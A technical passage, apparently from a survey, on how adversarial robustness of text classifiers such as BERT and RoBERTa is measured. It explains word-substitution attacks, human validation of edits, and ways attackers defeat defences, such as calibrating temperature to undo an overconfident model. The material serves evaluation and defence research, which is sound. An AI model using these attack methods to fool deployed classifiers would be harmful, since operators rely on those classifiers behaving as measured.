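Balashankar and colleagues wanted to train classifiers on edited texts without paying people to label them all. They first trained a helper model on 100 human-labelled edits to predict an edited text's label from that text, the original text and the original label. The helper then labelled about 900 more edits, and the researchers trained a RoBERTa classifier on the whole collection. The table gives the classifier's error rates on SST-2 for each type of edit. For the last column, the researchers left the type of edit being tested out of the training data for both models.

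| Type of edit | No edited texts in training | All types in training | This type withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 19.1% | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Quantifier | 18.1% | 1.8% | 13.0% |
| Lexical | 21.4% | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Resemantic | 20.7% | 1.4% | 13.3% |
| Insert | 17.5% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| Delete | 21.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Restructure | 18.3% | 2.0% | 10.8% |
| Shuffle | 17.4% | 2.1% | 9.0% |

Without edited texts in training, the error rates ranged from 17.4% to 21.4%. Training on all eight types of edited text reduced them to 1.4–2.2%. When the tested type was missing from training, they ranged from 5.0% to 13.3% and averaged 9.4%, about five times as high as when it was included.

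A little over half of the improvement therefore carries over to an unfamiliar type of edit. It carries over best for insertions and deletions, perhaps because training on one helps with the other, and worst for quantifiers. The differences between individual types are uncertain because the 1,000 test texts are divided among eight types, with only about 125 each. But the gap between familiar and unfamiliar edits is too large and consistent to be chance.

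Another result from the same experiment supports this reading. A classifier trained on only the 100 human-labelled edits, which were not restricted to certain types, had error rates between 2.6% and 7.2%. On average, it did better than the classifier trained on a larger set that lacked the tested type.

Withholding a type of edit from the helper alone did almost no harm. The helper's labels were still good enough to keep the final error rates between 1.5% and 2.5%. The classifier itself needs training on a type of edit to handle it well.

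Even the withheld types of edit came from the same generator and the same film reviews as the training edits. Edits by other people differ more from the training edits. Training on Polyjuice edits lowered the error rate from 7.8% to 5.5% on the IMDB contrast sets written by Gardner and colleagues, and from 13.5% to 9.9% on the reviews collected by Kaushik and colleagues. Both reductions are a little over a quarter, compared with 90% on Polyjuice edits of the types used in training. A counterfactual accuracy of 98% is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on kinds of edits that were absent from training, and an attacker can choose such edits.

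### Results from 2026

Language models can now write the training edits. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes *iFlip*, a method in which a language model edits a text and submits it to a classifier. If the prediction doesn't change to the target label, the language model receives feedback and tries again. The feedback can be, for example, a written critique or a list of the words that most influenced the prediction, as estimated by SHAP.

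The researchers then trained classifiers on original texts plus edited ones and tested them on human-edited IMDB reviews and SNLI pairs. OLMo2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, wrote the generated edits. The table includes two of the six iFlip variants, and its SNLI columns are for edited hypotheses.

| Edited texts added to training | IMDB, original | IMDB, edited by people | SNLI, original | SNLI, edited by people |
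|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 50.1% | 40.9% | 33.9% |
| Written by people | 92.7% | 91.3% | 58.4% | 57.0% |
| iFlip with SHAP | 91.3% | 90.3% | 40.3% | 35.8% |
| iFlip with written critiques | 90.7% | 72.0% | 37.5% | 33.8% |

On film reviews, the edits made with SHAP were almost as useful as human ones. On SNLI, all generated edits were much less useful than human ones. However, the classifier trained without added edits scored only 40.9% on original SNLI pairs, where guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. It had barely learned the task, so its low score on edited pairs is weak evidence of how it responds to edits.

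The two iFlip variants differ by less than a point on original reviews and by 18 points on human-edited ones. Neither an ordinary test set nor the label flipping rate, the usual score for counterfactual explanations, would have shown the larger gap. The label flipping rate is the share of edits that change the classifier's prediction. It was 98.4% with written critiques and 96.8% with SHAP, yet the variant with written critiques produced much worse training data. Wang, Wang and Feldhus find a moderate correlation between the quality of the edits and the benefit of training on them, but a high flipping rate alone doesn't ensure high counterfactual accuracy.

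### Answers that should have changed

A word-level attack looks for classifiers that change their answer too easily. The failed IMDB pairs show the opposite fault. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call these two kinds of failure fickle and obstinate. Suppose a classifier $f$ is right about the text $x$, and let $O$ again stand for the label that people would give. An edited text $x'$ is then

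$$\text{fickle if } f(x') \neq f(x) \text{ and } O(x') = O(x), \qquad \text{obstinate if } f(x') = f(x) \text{ and } O(x') \neq O(x)$$

In this field, a valid adversarial example usually means a fickle one. Only counterfactual accuracy counts an obstinate example as an error. Exact-match accuracy against the original label counts it as a success for the classifier, and human filtering removes it.

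In one of the paper's examples, from the question-pair dataset QQP, BERT was 92.2% confident that a question about the difference between analog and digital systems matched another about the "main difference". Replacing "difference" with "sameness" in one of the questions raised BERT's confidence in the match to 97.6%.

In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) built an attack to find such cases. They used SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about short passages. Some of the questions can't be answered from the passage, and a model should reply that they have no answer. In one passage, Spanish forces capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. BERT answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98% when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, and with 99% when asked what Robert Oppenheimer was renamed to.

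The attack replaces names in the question with other names of the same type, or words with others of the same part of speech. It succeeds when the model gives its old answer $\hat{y}$ with a higher probability than before:

$$P(\hat{y} \mid x') > P(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

This criterion is stricter than requiring the same answer, since it excludes cases in which the model became less sure. The search keeps the five most promising versions at each step and tries up to 256 replacements for each, for up to six steps. Replacing names succeeded on 54.7% of the questions that BERT had tried to answer, and the success rate reached 95% when other words were replaced.

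Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind and judged 84% of those with names and 51% of those with other words to be valid. The rest included ungrammatical questions, incoherent ones such as "Who built the monks?", and paraphrases with the same answer as the original. Multiplying each attack's success rate by its share of valid edits gives a little under half of the questions for both, so most of the large difference between them disappears.

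### The trade-off with resistance to synonyms

Training a classifier to ignore harmless edits may also teach it to ignore important ones. Tramèr and colleagues make this argument for images, where their guaranteed digit classifier kept its answer after a 3 had become a 5. The cause is a mismatch between the distance that a defence uses and the judgement of people. Let $x_s$ be a version of a text with synonyms and $x_a$ a version with an antonym. It can happen that

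$$O(x_s) = O(x), \qquad O(x_a) \neq O(x), \qquad \text{but} \qquad \text{dist}(x, x_s) > \text{dist}(x, x_a)$$

A paraphrase may replace six words and keep a text's meaning, while changing the single word "good" to "bad" can reverse it, even though the two words have nearby vectors. If a classifier gives the same answer for every text within the paraphrase's distance of the original, it must also wrongly give that answer for the text with the antonym.

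Tramèr and colleagues also attribute classifiers' excessive invariance to features in standard datasets that predict the label and remain after small changes to the input. Genre words may be such features in film reviews. "Horror" predicts a negative label, and the word remains when an editor rewrites the review as positive.

Chen and colleagues tested the argument on text, using the inference dataset MNLI. Their synonym attack resembles TextFooler and can replace any number of words. Their antonym attack replaces only one word with an antonym from WordNet, and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. They left out pairs labelled neutral because an antonym might not change that label.

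They compared ordinary training with three other methods. SAFER randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training. A2T, in this role a training method, adds the edits found by the attack of the same name. Balanced training, their own proposal, uses both synonyms and antonyms. In one version, it adds this term to the ordinary training loss:

$$\alpha\, d(x, x_s) + \beta \max\left(0,\, m - d(x, x_a)\right)$$

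Here $d$ is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts. The term penalises the model when a text with synonyms swapped in is far from the original, and when a text with an antonym swapped in is closer to the original than the margin $m$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each part. The table gives results for a variant that processes the original and both edited texts together.

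| Model and training | Accuracy on originals | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
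| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER gave the strongest protection against synonyms but made both models more vulnerable to antonyms, by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Testing only with the synonym attack would have missed this problem, as would testing BERT only on the original texts, where its accuracy barely changed.

The trade-off is not inevitable, however. A2T reduced the success of the synonym attack by more than a third and left the antonym figures within about a point of ordinary training. Balanced training improved on ordinary training on both measures, although it protected against synonyms much less than SAFER did. It also used the same kind of antonym replacement as the test, which may explain part of its advantage.

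The antonym figures assume that an antonym always changes the correct label, the reverse of the label-invariance assumption. Chen and colleagues give a counterexample. If "great" becomes "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", the sentence still supports the conclusion that "we should have some outdoor activities". A model that keeps its answer is right, but the attack counts it as a failure. Some of the rise under SAFER could therefore come from correct answers on edits that the ordinarily trained model got wrong. People would have to label the antonym edits to find out how much.

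Welbl and colleagues found a trade-off when they trained BERT on questions with randomly replaced names, for which the correct reply was that there is no answer. The success rate of their attack fell from 54.7% to 18.9%, while the overall share of exactly correct answers hardly changed, going from 73.0% to 73.4%. But the model became more likely to say that there was no answer, even when there was one. Its share of correct replies rose from 76.0% to 80.7% on questions without an answer and fell from 70.1% to 66.1% on answerable questions.

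### An average, not a worst case

The main limit of counterfactual accuracy is that workers, experts or a generator produce the edited texts without reference to the classifier, so nobody searches for edits it gets wrong. This makes comparisons fairer than on AdvGLUE, but a classifier can have high average accuracy on these texts even when damaging edits are easy to find.

Suppose a classifier gets 98% of edited texts right, and an attacker can choose among 50 edits of each original. If the errors were independent, about 64% of the originals would have at least one edit that the classifier gets wrong ($1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$). Errors tend to cluster, as they did on BoolQ, so the true share would probably be lower, but it could still be many times the average error rate of 2%.

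The reading-comprehension attack shows how much measured robustness can depend on the size of the search. After BERT had trained on replaced names, the attack succeeded on 4.5% of questions when it could try 32 names at each step and on 18.9% when it could try 256. Without this training, the larger search raised the success rate only from 44.0% to 54.7%. The defence therefore reduced the success rate by a factor of about ten under the smaller search, but only about three under the larger one. When Welbl and colleagues repeated the larger search with names that had not appeared in training, the attack succeeded on 20.7% of questions, so the defence worked almost as well against new names.

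Gardner and colleagues say that their sets have only negative predictive power. A wrong answer proves that a classifier mislabels some text close to the original, but a perfect score cannot prove that it labels all such texts correctly, because annotators can't label every possible edit. They describe the result as an upper bound on how well the classifier agrees with people on texts close to the original. A worst-case score would require searching over the edits and correctly labelling each one tried.

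## One attacked test set scored by each measure

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative. A word-level attack then changes its prediction on 720 of those 900 and fails on the other 180. People read the 720 edited reviews and find that 288 keep their original label, 252 now have the opposite one, and 180 are unclear. These figures are invented so that the measures can be compared on the same predictions.

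When the attack fails, the original review stays in the test set and counts as correct. The 100 reviews the classifier got wrong before the attack count as errors.

| Treatment of the 720 edited reviews | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Score all against their original labels | 180 / 1,000 | 18.0% |
| Count rejected edits as withstood | (180 + 432) / 1,000 | 61.2% |
| Drop rejected edits | 180 / (1,000 − 432) | 31.7% |
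| Score only the surviving edits | 0 / 288 | 0% |
| Score reversed reviews against their new label, drop unclear ones | (180 + 252) / (1,000 − 180) | 52.7% |

The first score is exact-match accuracy, and the next three are versions of human-filtered accuracy. Two of these, 61.2% and 31.7%, differ by almost 30 points although they use the same human verdicts. The 0% score was guaranteed because every surviving edit fooled this classifier.

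The attack success rate varies in the same way. It is 80% (720/900) if all edits count, 32% (288/900) if rejected edits count as failures of the attack, and 61.5% (288/468) if rejected edits are excluded from the calculation.

Without human judgments, human-filtered accuracy could lie anywhere between accuracy under attack and clean accuracy. For the 200 reviews in TextAttack's example, that range is 14.5% to 78.5%.

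### Why 52.7% is not an ordinary counterfactual accuracy

The last score in the table compares predictions on reversed reviews with their new labels, as counterfactual accuracy does, but the way the attack selects reviews determines the result in advance. The attack keeps a review only if the classifier switches to the other label. In a two-class task, that label is now the correct one for all 252 reversed reviews, so all 252 predictions must be right. For the same reason, all 288 predictions on reviews that kept their label must be wrong.

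On the 540 edited reviews with a clear label, accuracy is 252/540, or 46.7%, which is the share of labels that the attack reversed. The overall score would have been 87.8% if the attack had reversed all 540 labels and 22.0% if it had reversed none, even though the classifier's predictions would be the same. A careless attack that reverses more labels therefore makes the classifier look better.

In a two-class task, this score is another version of human-filtered accuracy. Counting the reversed reviews as withstood and dropping the unclear ones gives the same 52.7%. With more than two labels, the results can differ. If an edit turns a sports report into a business report and the classifier predicts "politics", it is wrong under both the old label and the new one.

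An ordinary counterfactual test uses edits that nobody selected for their effect on the classifier, such as the generated edits Balashankar and colleagues used. Suppose we test the same classifier on a separate set of 500 pairs, each with an original review and an edited version that has the opposite label. It classifies 400 of the edited reviews correctly, and both versions correctly in 360 pairs. Its counterfactual accuracy is 80% and its contrast consistency is 72%.

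If the classifier also gets 450 of the 500 originals right, it is right before the edit and wrong after it in 90 pairs. None of the five scores in the table counts these obstinate errors, in which the classifier keeps an answer that is no longer correct.

Some of these errors may be among the 180 reviews on which the attack failed. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, people tried to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words. Raters found the original sentiment in 58% of the successful edits and 90% of the unsuccessful ones. The other 10% of unsuccessful edits may include rating errors, but some of those edits probably changed the sentiment without changing the classifier's answer. If researchers scored the 180 reviews on the last edit the attack tried, and 10% of those edits had reversed the label, the 52.7% would fall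 to 50.5%.

### Judging only a sample

Having several people read 720 reviews is expensive, so researchers often use a sample. *TextDecepter* (2020), which describes an attack on classifiers that return only a label, used human judgements of 100 edited film reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava also audited 100 edits.

If people judge $m$ of the $S$ successful edits and find that a share $\hat{k}$ keep their label, the estimate with rejected edits counted as withstood, and its 95% margin of error, are

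$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C - S\hat{k}}{n}, \qquad \text{margin} = 1.96 \cdot \frac{S}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\hat{k}(1-\hat{k})}{m}}$$

Suppose people judge a random 100 of the 720 reviews and decide that 40 keep their label. The estimate is again 61.2%, but the margin is 6.9 points, so the 95% range is about 54% to 68%. Correcting for the fact that the sample covers a seventh of all the edits narrows the range slightly, to about 55% to 68%. The score with rejected edits dropped would range from about 28% to 36%.

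When researchers compare two classifiers using a separate sample for each, the sampling errors combine. With figures like these, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points. Reducing the margin for a single classifier to 2 points would require judging about 450 of the 720 reviews.

The margins in published tables often leave out the uncertainty that comes from having people judge only a sample of the edits. Raman and colleagues trained each model three times and tested it on the same 1,000 items, so their margins show how much the results vary between training runs. In their main comparison, the margins for accuracy under TextFooler are at most 2.4 points.

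A larger sample does not reduce the judges' errors. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22% of unedited reviews. If single readers with that error rate judged 720 edits that had all kept their label, they would wrongly reject about 81. Counting those 81 as attacks the classifier withstood would raise its score from 18.0% to 26.1%.

### Two classifiers that change places

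The table compares the classifier described so far, A, with a second invented classifier, B. Both are tested on the same 1,000 reviews under the same attack, and on the separate set of 500 edited reviews.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 900 | 900 |
| Prediction changed by the attack | 720 | 600 |
| Edited review keeps its label | 288 | 480 |
| Edited review has the opposite label | 252 | 60 |
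| Edited review is unclear | 180 | 60 |
| **Accuracy against original labels** | 18.0% | 30.0% |
| **Rejected edits count as withstood** | 61.2% | 42.0% |
| **Rejected edits dropped** | 31.7% | 34.1% |
| **New labels, unclear reviews dropped** | 52.7% | 38.3% |
| **Separate edited reviews** | 80.0% | 62.0% |

B scores higher than A against the original labels and when researchers drop rejected edits, but A scores higher on the other three measures. The ranking therefore changes even between two versions of human-filtered accuracy.

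Exact match counts responses to real changes in meaning as errors. A's result on the separate reviews suggests that A responds to more of these changes, which would partly explain its lower exact-match score.

The attack found fewer valid edits against A (288) than against B (480), but this doesn't prove that A is more robust, because the attack stopped at its first success on each review, whether or not the edit was valid. If the attack had kept searching for valid edits, A's accuracy could have been between 18.0% and 61.2%, and B's between 30.0% and 42.0%. These ranges overlap, so only rerunning the attack with invalid edits ruled out could show which classifier is more robust.

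### Rankings in published results

*Adversarial GLUE* reports attack success rates before and after filtering, but uses them to compare attacks, not classifiers. The table gives its results for the five word-level attacks on the inference task MNLI, averaged over the three source models.

| Attack | Success rate before filtering | Success rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| PSO | 78.5% | 3.5% |
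| TextBugger | 69.4% | 8.9% |
| CompAttack | 68.6% | 3.1% |
| BERT-Attack | 65.0% | 2.6% |
| TextFooler | 61.5% | 1.6% |

PSO's rate was nine points higher than TextBugger's before filtering, but afterwards TextBugger's was more than two and a half times PSO's. Both the automatic filters and the human judgements contributed to this change.

The formula printed for the success rate puts the fraction inside the sum:

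$$\sum_{(x,y)} \frac{\mathbf{1}[f(\mathcal{A}(x)) \neq y]}{\mathbf{1}[f(x) = y]}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the attacked version of text $x$. Taken literally, the formula divides by zero for every text the model got wrong before the attack. The developers presumably divided one total by the other, as in the usual definition.

Chen and colleagues compared SAFER with balanced training and found that the classifiers' ranking reversed between synonym and antonym attacks on both MNLI and QQP. On QQP, the synonym attack succeeded against RoBERTa on 4.9% of texts after SAFER training and 16.9% after balanced training. The antonym attack succeeded on 46.1% after SAFER and 13.0% after balanced training.

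If a combined score weights the two rates by the shares of synonym and antonym edits in the test set, SAFER scores higher when antonyms make up less than about 27% of the edits, and balanced training scores higher when they make up more. This again assumes that every antonym changes the correct label.

*TextShield* (2023) criticises other defence research for not checking whether attacks preserve labels. It reports a human check of 200 adversarial sentences and several defences' F1 scores on the checked sentences. F1 combines precision and recall, so these scores can't be converted into any of the accuracies above without the underlying counts.

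### What a paper must disclose

The scores for A and B require only a few counts, but published human evaluations often lack some of them. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports an automatic success rate of over 99% for its attack. Human evaluators judged that only 7% of the edits preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. All the judged texts came from one fact-checking dataset, and 96% were from attacks on a single model.

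If the 720 edits in the invented case had split in the same proportions, A would have scored 85.0% with rejected edits counted as withstood and 54.5% with them dropped. A score against new labels could not be calculated, because "changed the meaning" does not show whether the label changed or what it became.

The score can depend more on what the judges are asked than on anything else. Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful edits are valid, while the label judgements that Dyrmishi and colleagues collected imply that about 96% keep their label. If rejected edits count as attacks withstood, A would score 87.1% with the first rate and 20.9% with the second.

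Researchers also need to state how they combined the judges' answers. *Adversarial GLUE* requires four of five votes for the original label, while Asthana and colleagues use the median of five ratings. Suppose three of five readers chose the original label for 100 of the 180 unclear reviews. A simple majority rule would count those reviews as valid, and A's score would fall from 61.2% to 51.2%.

Label-preservation rates are also hard to interpret without success rates. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a paraphrasing model that kept the correct label in every case in a small human check. After training to fool a classifier, the model kept the label in only 59% of cases, but it fooled the classifier about eight times as often, so it produced nearly five times as many valid adversarial examples from the same number of texts (8 × 0.59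 ≈ 4.7). According to the paper, there are no "standard settings" for measuring label preservation, so rates from different papers are hard to compare.

For other researchers to recompute a score, a paper should disclose:

- the number of test items, how many the classifier got right before the attack, and on how many of those the attack changed the prediction
- the version of the attack, its constraints and query limit, and the rule for turning the classifier's output into a label
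- whether an item on which the attack failed counts with its original text or the last edit tried
- how many edited texts people judged, how the researchers chose them, and which attack run they came from
- what the judges saw, the exact question, the number of judges per text, and the rule for combining their answers, including ties
- how often the same judges disagreed with the labels of unedited texts
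- how many edited texts kept their label, changed it or became unclear, with the new label of each changed text
- whether rejected edits count as withstood or leave the test set
- for a separate counterfactual test, who or what produced the edits, what share of them change the label, and the result for both members of each pair

The attack run matters because the query limit can affect the quality of the edits, as it probably did in the two evaluations by Guo and colleagues.

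Most of this information fits in a file with one row per test item, containing the original and edited texts, their labels, the predictions before and after the attack, and each judge's answer. Totals can hide large disagreements about individual items. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) shows this for attacks meant to make language models give harmful answers. Eight automatic evaluators measured success rates from 1.9% to 7.7% on the same 1,040 responses. People counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. OpenAI's moderation tool counted 58, or 5.6%, but it missed 35 of the 48 and included 45 that people had rejected.

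## What an adaptive attacker does to each score

Even a paper that discloses every count describes only the attacks its researchers ran. An adaptive attacker may find edits that those attacks missed.

### Two opposite biases

Invalid edits make a classifier look weaker than it is, because a correct answer to a changed text counts as an error. A weak search has the opposite effect, because it misses edits that would have fooled the classifier.

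As before, the classifier gets $C$ of $n$ texts right, and the attack's successes consist of $V$ valid and $R$ invalid edits. Let $M$ be the number of other items for which a valid, prediction-changing edit exists within the attack's rules, although the search did not return it. The strongest valid attack would succeed on $V + M$ items, so the true accuracy is $(C - V - M)/n$. Subtracting this from the measured scores gives their errors:

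$$\text{exact-match error} = \frac{M - R}{n}, \qquad \text{human-filtered error} = \frac{M}{n}$$

The human-filtered score here counts rejected edits as withstood. This removes $R$ but leaves $M$, so if the human judges are right, the score can be too high but never too low. The exact-match score can err in either direction.

In the invented case of classifier A, people accepted 288 edits and rejected 432, and the attack failed on 180 reviews. If valid edits exist for 250 of the 432 reviews with rejected edits and for 50 of the 180 where the attack failed, $M$ is 300 and the true accuracy is 31.2%. The exact-match score of 18.0% is then 13.2 points too low, and the filtered score of 61.2% is 30 points too high, so filtering makes the error larger. Dropping the rejected items gives 31.7%, which is close to the true accuracy only by coincidence, because it does not depend on $M$.

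### Stopping at an invalid success

Most of $M$ in this example comes from searches that stopped at an invalid edit. Counting the reviews from those searches as withstood treats the classifier as if it had also resisted a further search for a valid edit, which nobody ran.

Suppose each prediction-changing edit has a 40% chance of being valid, independently of the others. An attack that stops at the first such edit returns a valid one for 40% of reviews. If it could find three per review, at least one would be valid for 78% of reviews ($1 - 0.6^3$). That would raise the number of valid successes against classifier A from 288 to about 564 and lower its accuracy from 61.2% to 33.6%. The real change would probably be smaller, because some reviews may have no valid edit.

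The remedy is to rerun the attack with the validity check inside the search. When an edit changes the prediction, a judge checks whether the original label is still correct. If it isn't, the program discards the edit and continues searching. Part of this continued search needs no extra classifier queries, because TextFooler has already tried every surviving replacement for the current word and may have found several that change the prediction.

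However, if the search includes an automatic judge, the attack tends to find the judge's mistakes, because it keeps trying edits until one passes. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of invalid edits and the search tries ten of them, the chance that at least one passes is 65%, assuming independent errors.

People therefore still need to read the edits that the search returns. Researchers can then ban the rejected edits and rerun the attack on those items. If people rejected 60% each time and the attack always found another edit, three rounds for classifier A would take 720 + 432 + 259 = 1,411 judgements, about twice as many as one round. Stricter similarity thresholds inside the search, like those of Morris and colleagues, take less work but also exclude valid edits.

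### Extreme confidence

A defence can make a search for adversarial examples fail without removing any of them. Raina, Tan and colleagues showed this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) by changing only a classifier's confidence scores.

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $l_c$ for each label $c$ and then converts the logits into probabilities. Dividing them by a temperature $T$ changes how confident the classifier appears:

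$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i/T)}$$

A very low softmax temperature pushes the probability of the predicted label towards 100%, and a very high one pushes all labels towards equal probabilities. Neither changes the order of the labels, so the predictions stay the same. But attacks such as TextFooler choose edits by how much they lower the correct label's probability, and at either extreme edits barely change it.

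With two labels, a low temperature probably disrupts TextFooler through rounding. Suppose the correct label's logit leads by 6, and an edit reduces the lead to 4. At a temperature of 1, the label's probability falls from 99.8% to 98.2%, so the attacker can see that the edit helped. At a temperature of 0.1, the leads become 60 and 40, and both probabilities are so close to 1 that ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. The attacker then sees no change. With unlimited precision, the edited text would still have the lower probability, because with two labels temperature cannot change which text scores lower.

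The table gives the accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on MR film reviews under four attacks. DeepWordBug changes letters, and the other three replace words. DDi-AT is a training method intended to improve robustness.

| Classifier | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Same classifier, very low temperature | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
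| The same, after calibration | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |
| DDi-AT training | 39.2% | 56.5% | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| The same, after calibration | 31.8% | 18.4% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| Ordinary training, very high temperature | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| The same, after calibration | 31.5% | 21.9% | 27.6% | 31.5% |
| The same, after temperature search | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.9% | 22.0% |

Lowering the temperature roughly tripled accuracy under TextFooler, PWWS and DeepWordBug without changing the classifier's answer to any text. Accuracy under BAE rose by only about a fifth.

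DDi-AT produced a similar effect by accident. One of its steps, which rescales the gradients used in training, made the classifier almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. When Raina and colleagues added only that step to ordinary training, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 47.2%. A researcher could easily mistake such an increase for real robustness.

The attacker can undo the effect by calibrating the classifier, which means choosing a temperature that makes its probabilities more realistic. With the logits and a set of labelled texts, the attacker finds the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest likelihood, attacks a copy of the classifier with rescaled scores, and submits the resulting edits to the original. Any edit that fools the copy also fools the original because temperature does not affect predictions.

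Calibration removed almost all of the apparent gain for overconfident classifiers. It did not work for the underconfident one, so the researchers also searched directly for the temperature at which an attack lowered accuracy the most. This search brought the scores close to those of ordinarily trained classifiers, but it takes many more queries, which the operator of an online classifier might notice.

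After calibration, DDi-AT was 0.6 points better than ordinary training under TextFooler and 2.8 points better under DeepWordBug. Training with rescaled gradients and a temperature of 200 produced a larger gain, raising accuracy under TextFooler from 18.8% to 26.8% after calibration, but it lowered clean accuracy by about one point. The 26.8% is still an upper bound because calibration removes only one obstacle to the attack's search.

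An attacker who receives only probabilities can rescale their logarithms in the same way, unless rounding has erased the differences. In that case, the attacker can use an attack that needs only labels, such as LBA. A fixed test set also avoids the problem, because its edits do not depend on the classifier's scores, but it may be a weaker test. Edits made against the ordinary classifier lowered DDi-AT's accuracy, but not as far as attacks with calibration did.

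In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) developed six checks for faults in gradient-based attacks and tested them on image, audio and malware classifiers. One check removes the limit on how far the attacker may change an input. The attack should then always succeed, so a failure points to a fault in the search. The equivalent for text would be to let the attack replace any word with any other. Even if an attack passes all six checks, a stronger one might still succeed.

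### Query limits and search methods

A search can also fail because the researchers stop it too soon. TextFooler queries the classifier once per word to rank the words before it replaces any. On a 231-word review, the average length in IMDB, a limit of 100 queries would end the attack before its first edit, and the classifier would keep its clean accuracy.

In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) note that a lower query budget gives higher accuracy under attack and that the field has no established protocol. They set no query limit in their own tests of a defence that rewrites each text before classifying it. They also define accuracy under attack as 100% minus the attack success rate, which gives a higher figure than the usual formula whenever clean accuracy is below 100%. By this definition, Jin and colleagues' result for BERT on MR would be 13.4% instead of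 11.5%.

A query limit is reasonable if it reflects a real restriction, such as a service that blocks users after 100 requests, but the resulting score applies only under that restriction. A curve of accuracy against the number of queries is more informative because it shows whether accuracy was still falling when the researchers stopped.

The search method also matters. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a genetic algorithm that keeps a collection of edited versions of a text and favours those closest to changing the prediction. It then combines the replacements from pairs of versions and adds new replacements at random positions. Unlike TextFooler's greedy search, it can drop a replacement that turns out not to help. The table compares its effect on accuracy with that of two older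 attacks.

| Classifier and dataset | Before attack | BAE | A2T | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MR | 76.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% |
| Recurrent network, MR | 77.9% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| BERT, MR | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| Convolutional network, AG News | 91.6% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 56.9% |
| Recurrent network, AG News | 91.6% | 73.5% | 77.5% | 62.1% |
| BERT, AG News | 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |

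The choice of attack changes the ranking of the classifiers. On AG News, the convolutional network is 4.7 points better than the recurrent one under A2T and 5.2 points worse under GAversary. The convolutional network almost matches BERT under A2T but is 16 points behind it under GAversary.

Better searching explains only part of GAversary's advantage. Against BERT on MR, it made an average of 133 queries per text, compared with 63 for BAE and 18 for A2T, and it changed 20.7% of the words, compared with 13.7% for BAE and 12.0% for A2T. It also has no minimum sentence similarity and no part-of-speech check. Singh and colleagues report that it repeatedly replaced "the" with "per". They did not ask people whether the labels were still correct after the changes.

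The lower accuracy may therefore reflect a smaller $M$, a larger $R$, or both. Morris and colleagues ran a genetic search under TextFooler's own constraints, and it gained only about four points over the greedy search.

### Sentences near the test set

A classifier can also resist every edit of a test sentence and still fail on a very similar sentence that isn't in the test set. In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) searched for such cases in SST-2.

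The attack searches for a sentence in which swapping two supposed synonyms changes the classifier's prediction. It starts with a test sentence that contains one of the synonyms and changes up to six other words, using a masked language model to keep the sentence natural. These changes may alter the sentence's meaning.

One test sentence compares a film to "a bad high school production of grease". The attack replaced "grease" with "musicals". A classifier trained to resist synonym swaps labelled the new sentence negative, but switched to positive when "unhealthy" replaced "bad".

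The researchers do not need to know the correct label of the new sentence. If the swap leaves the sentiment unchanged and the two predictions differ, one of them must be wrong.

The table gives attack success rates for four classifiers trained using methods with mathematical guarantees against synonym swaps. The genetic attack replaces words with listed synonyms and, like BAE, edits the test sentences themselves.

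| Classifier | Genetic attack | BAE | Double perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 28.0% | 63.1% | 88.4% |
| Convolutional network | 23.0% | 64.4% | 96.0% |
| Recurrent network | 24.0% | 61.0% | 77.5% |
| Small transformer | 56.0% | 71.6% | 96.2% |

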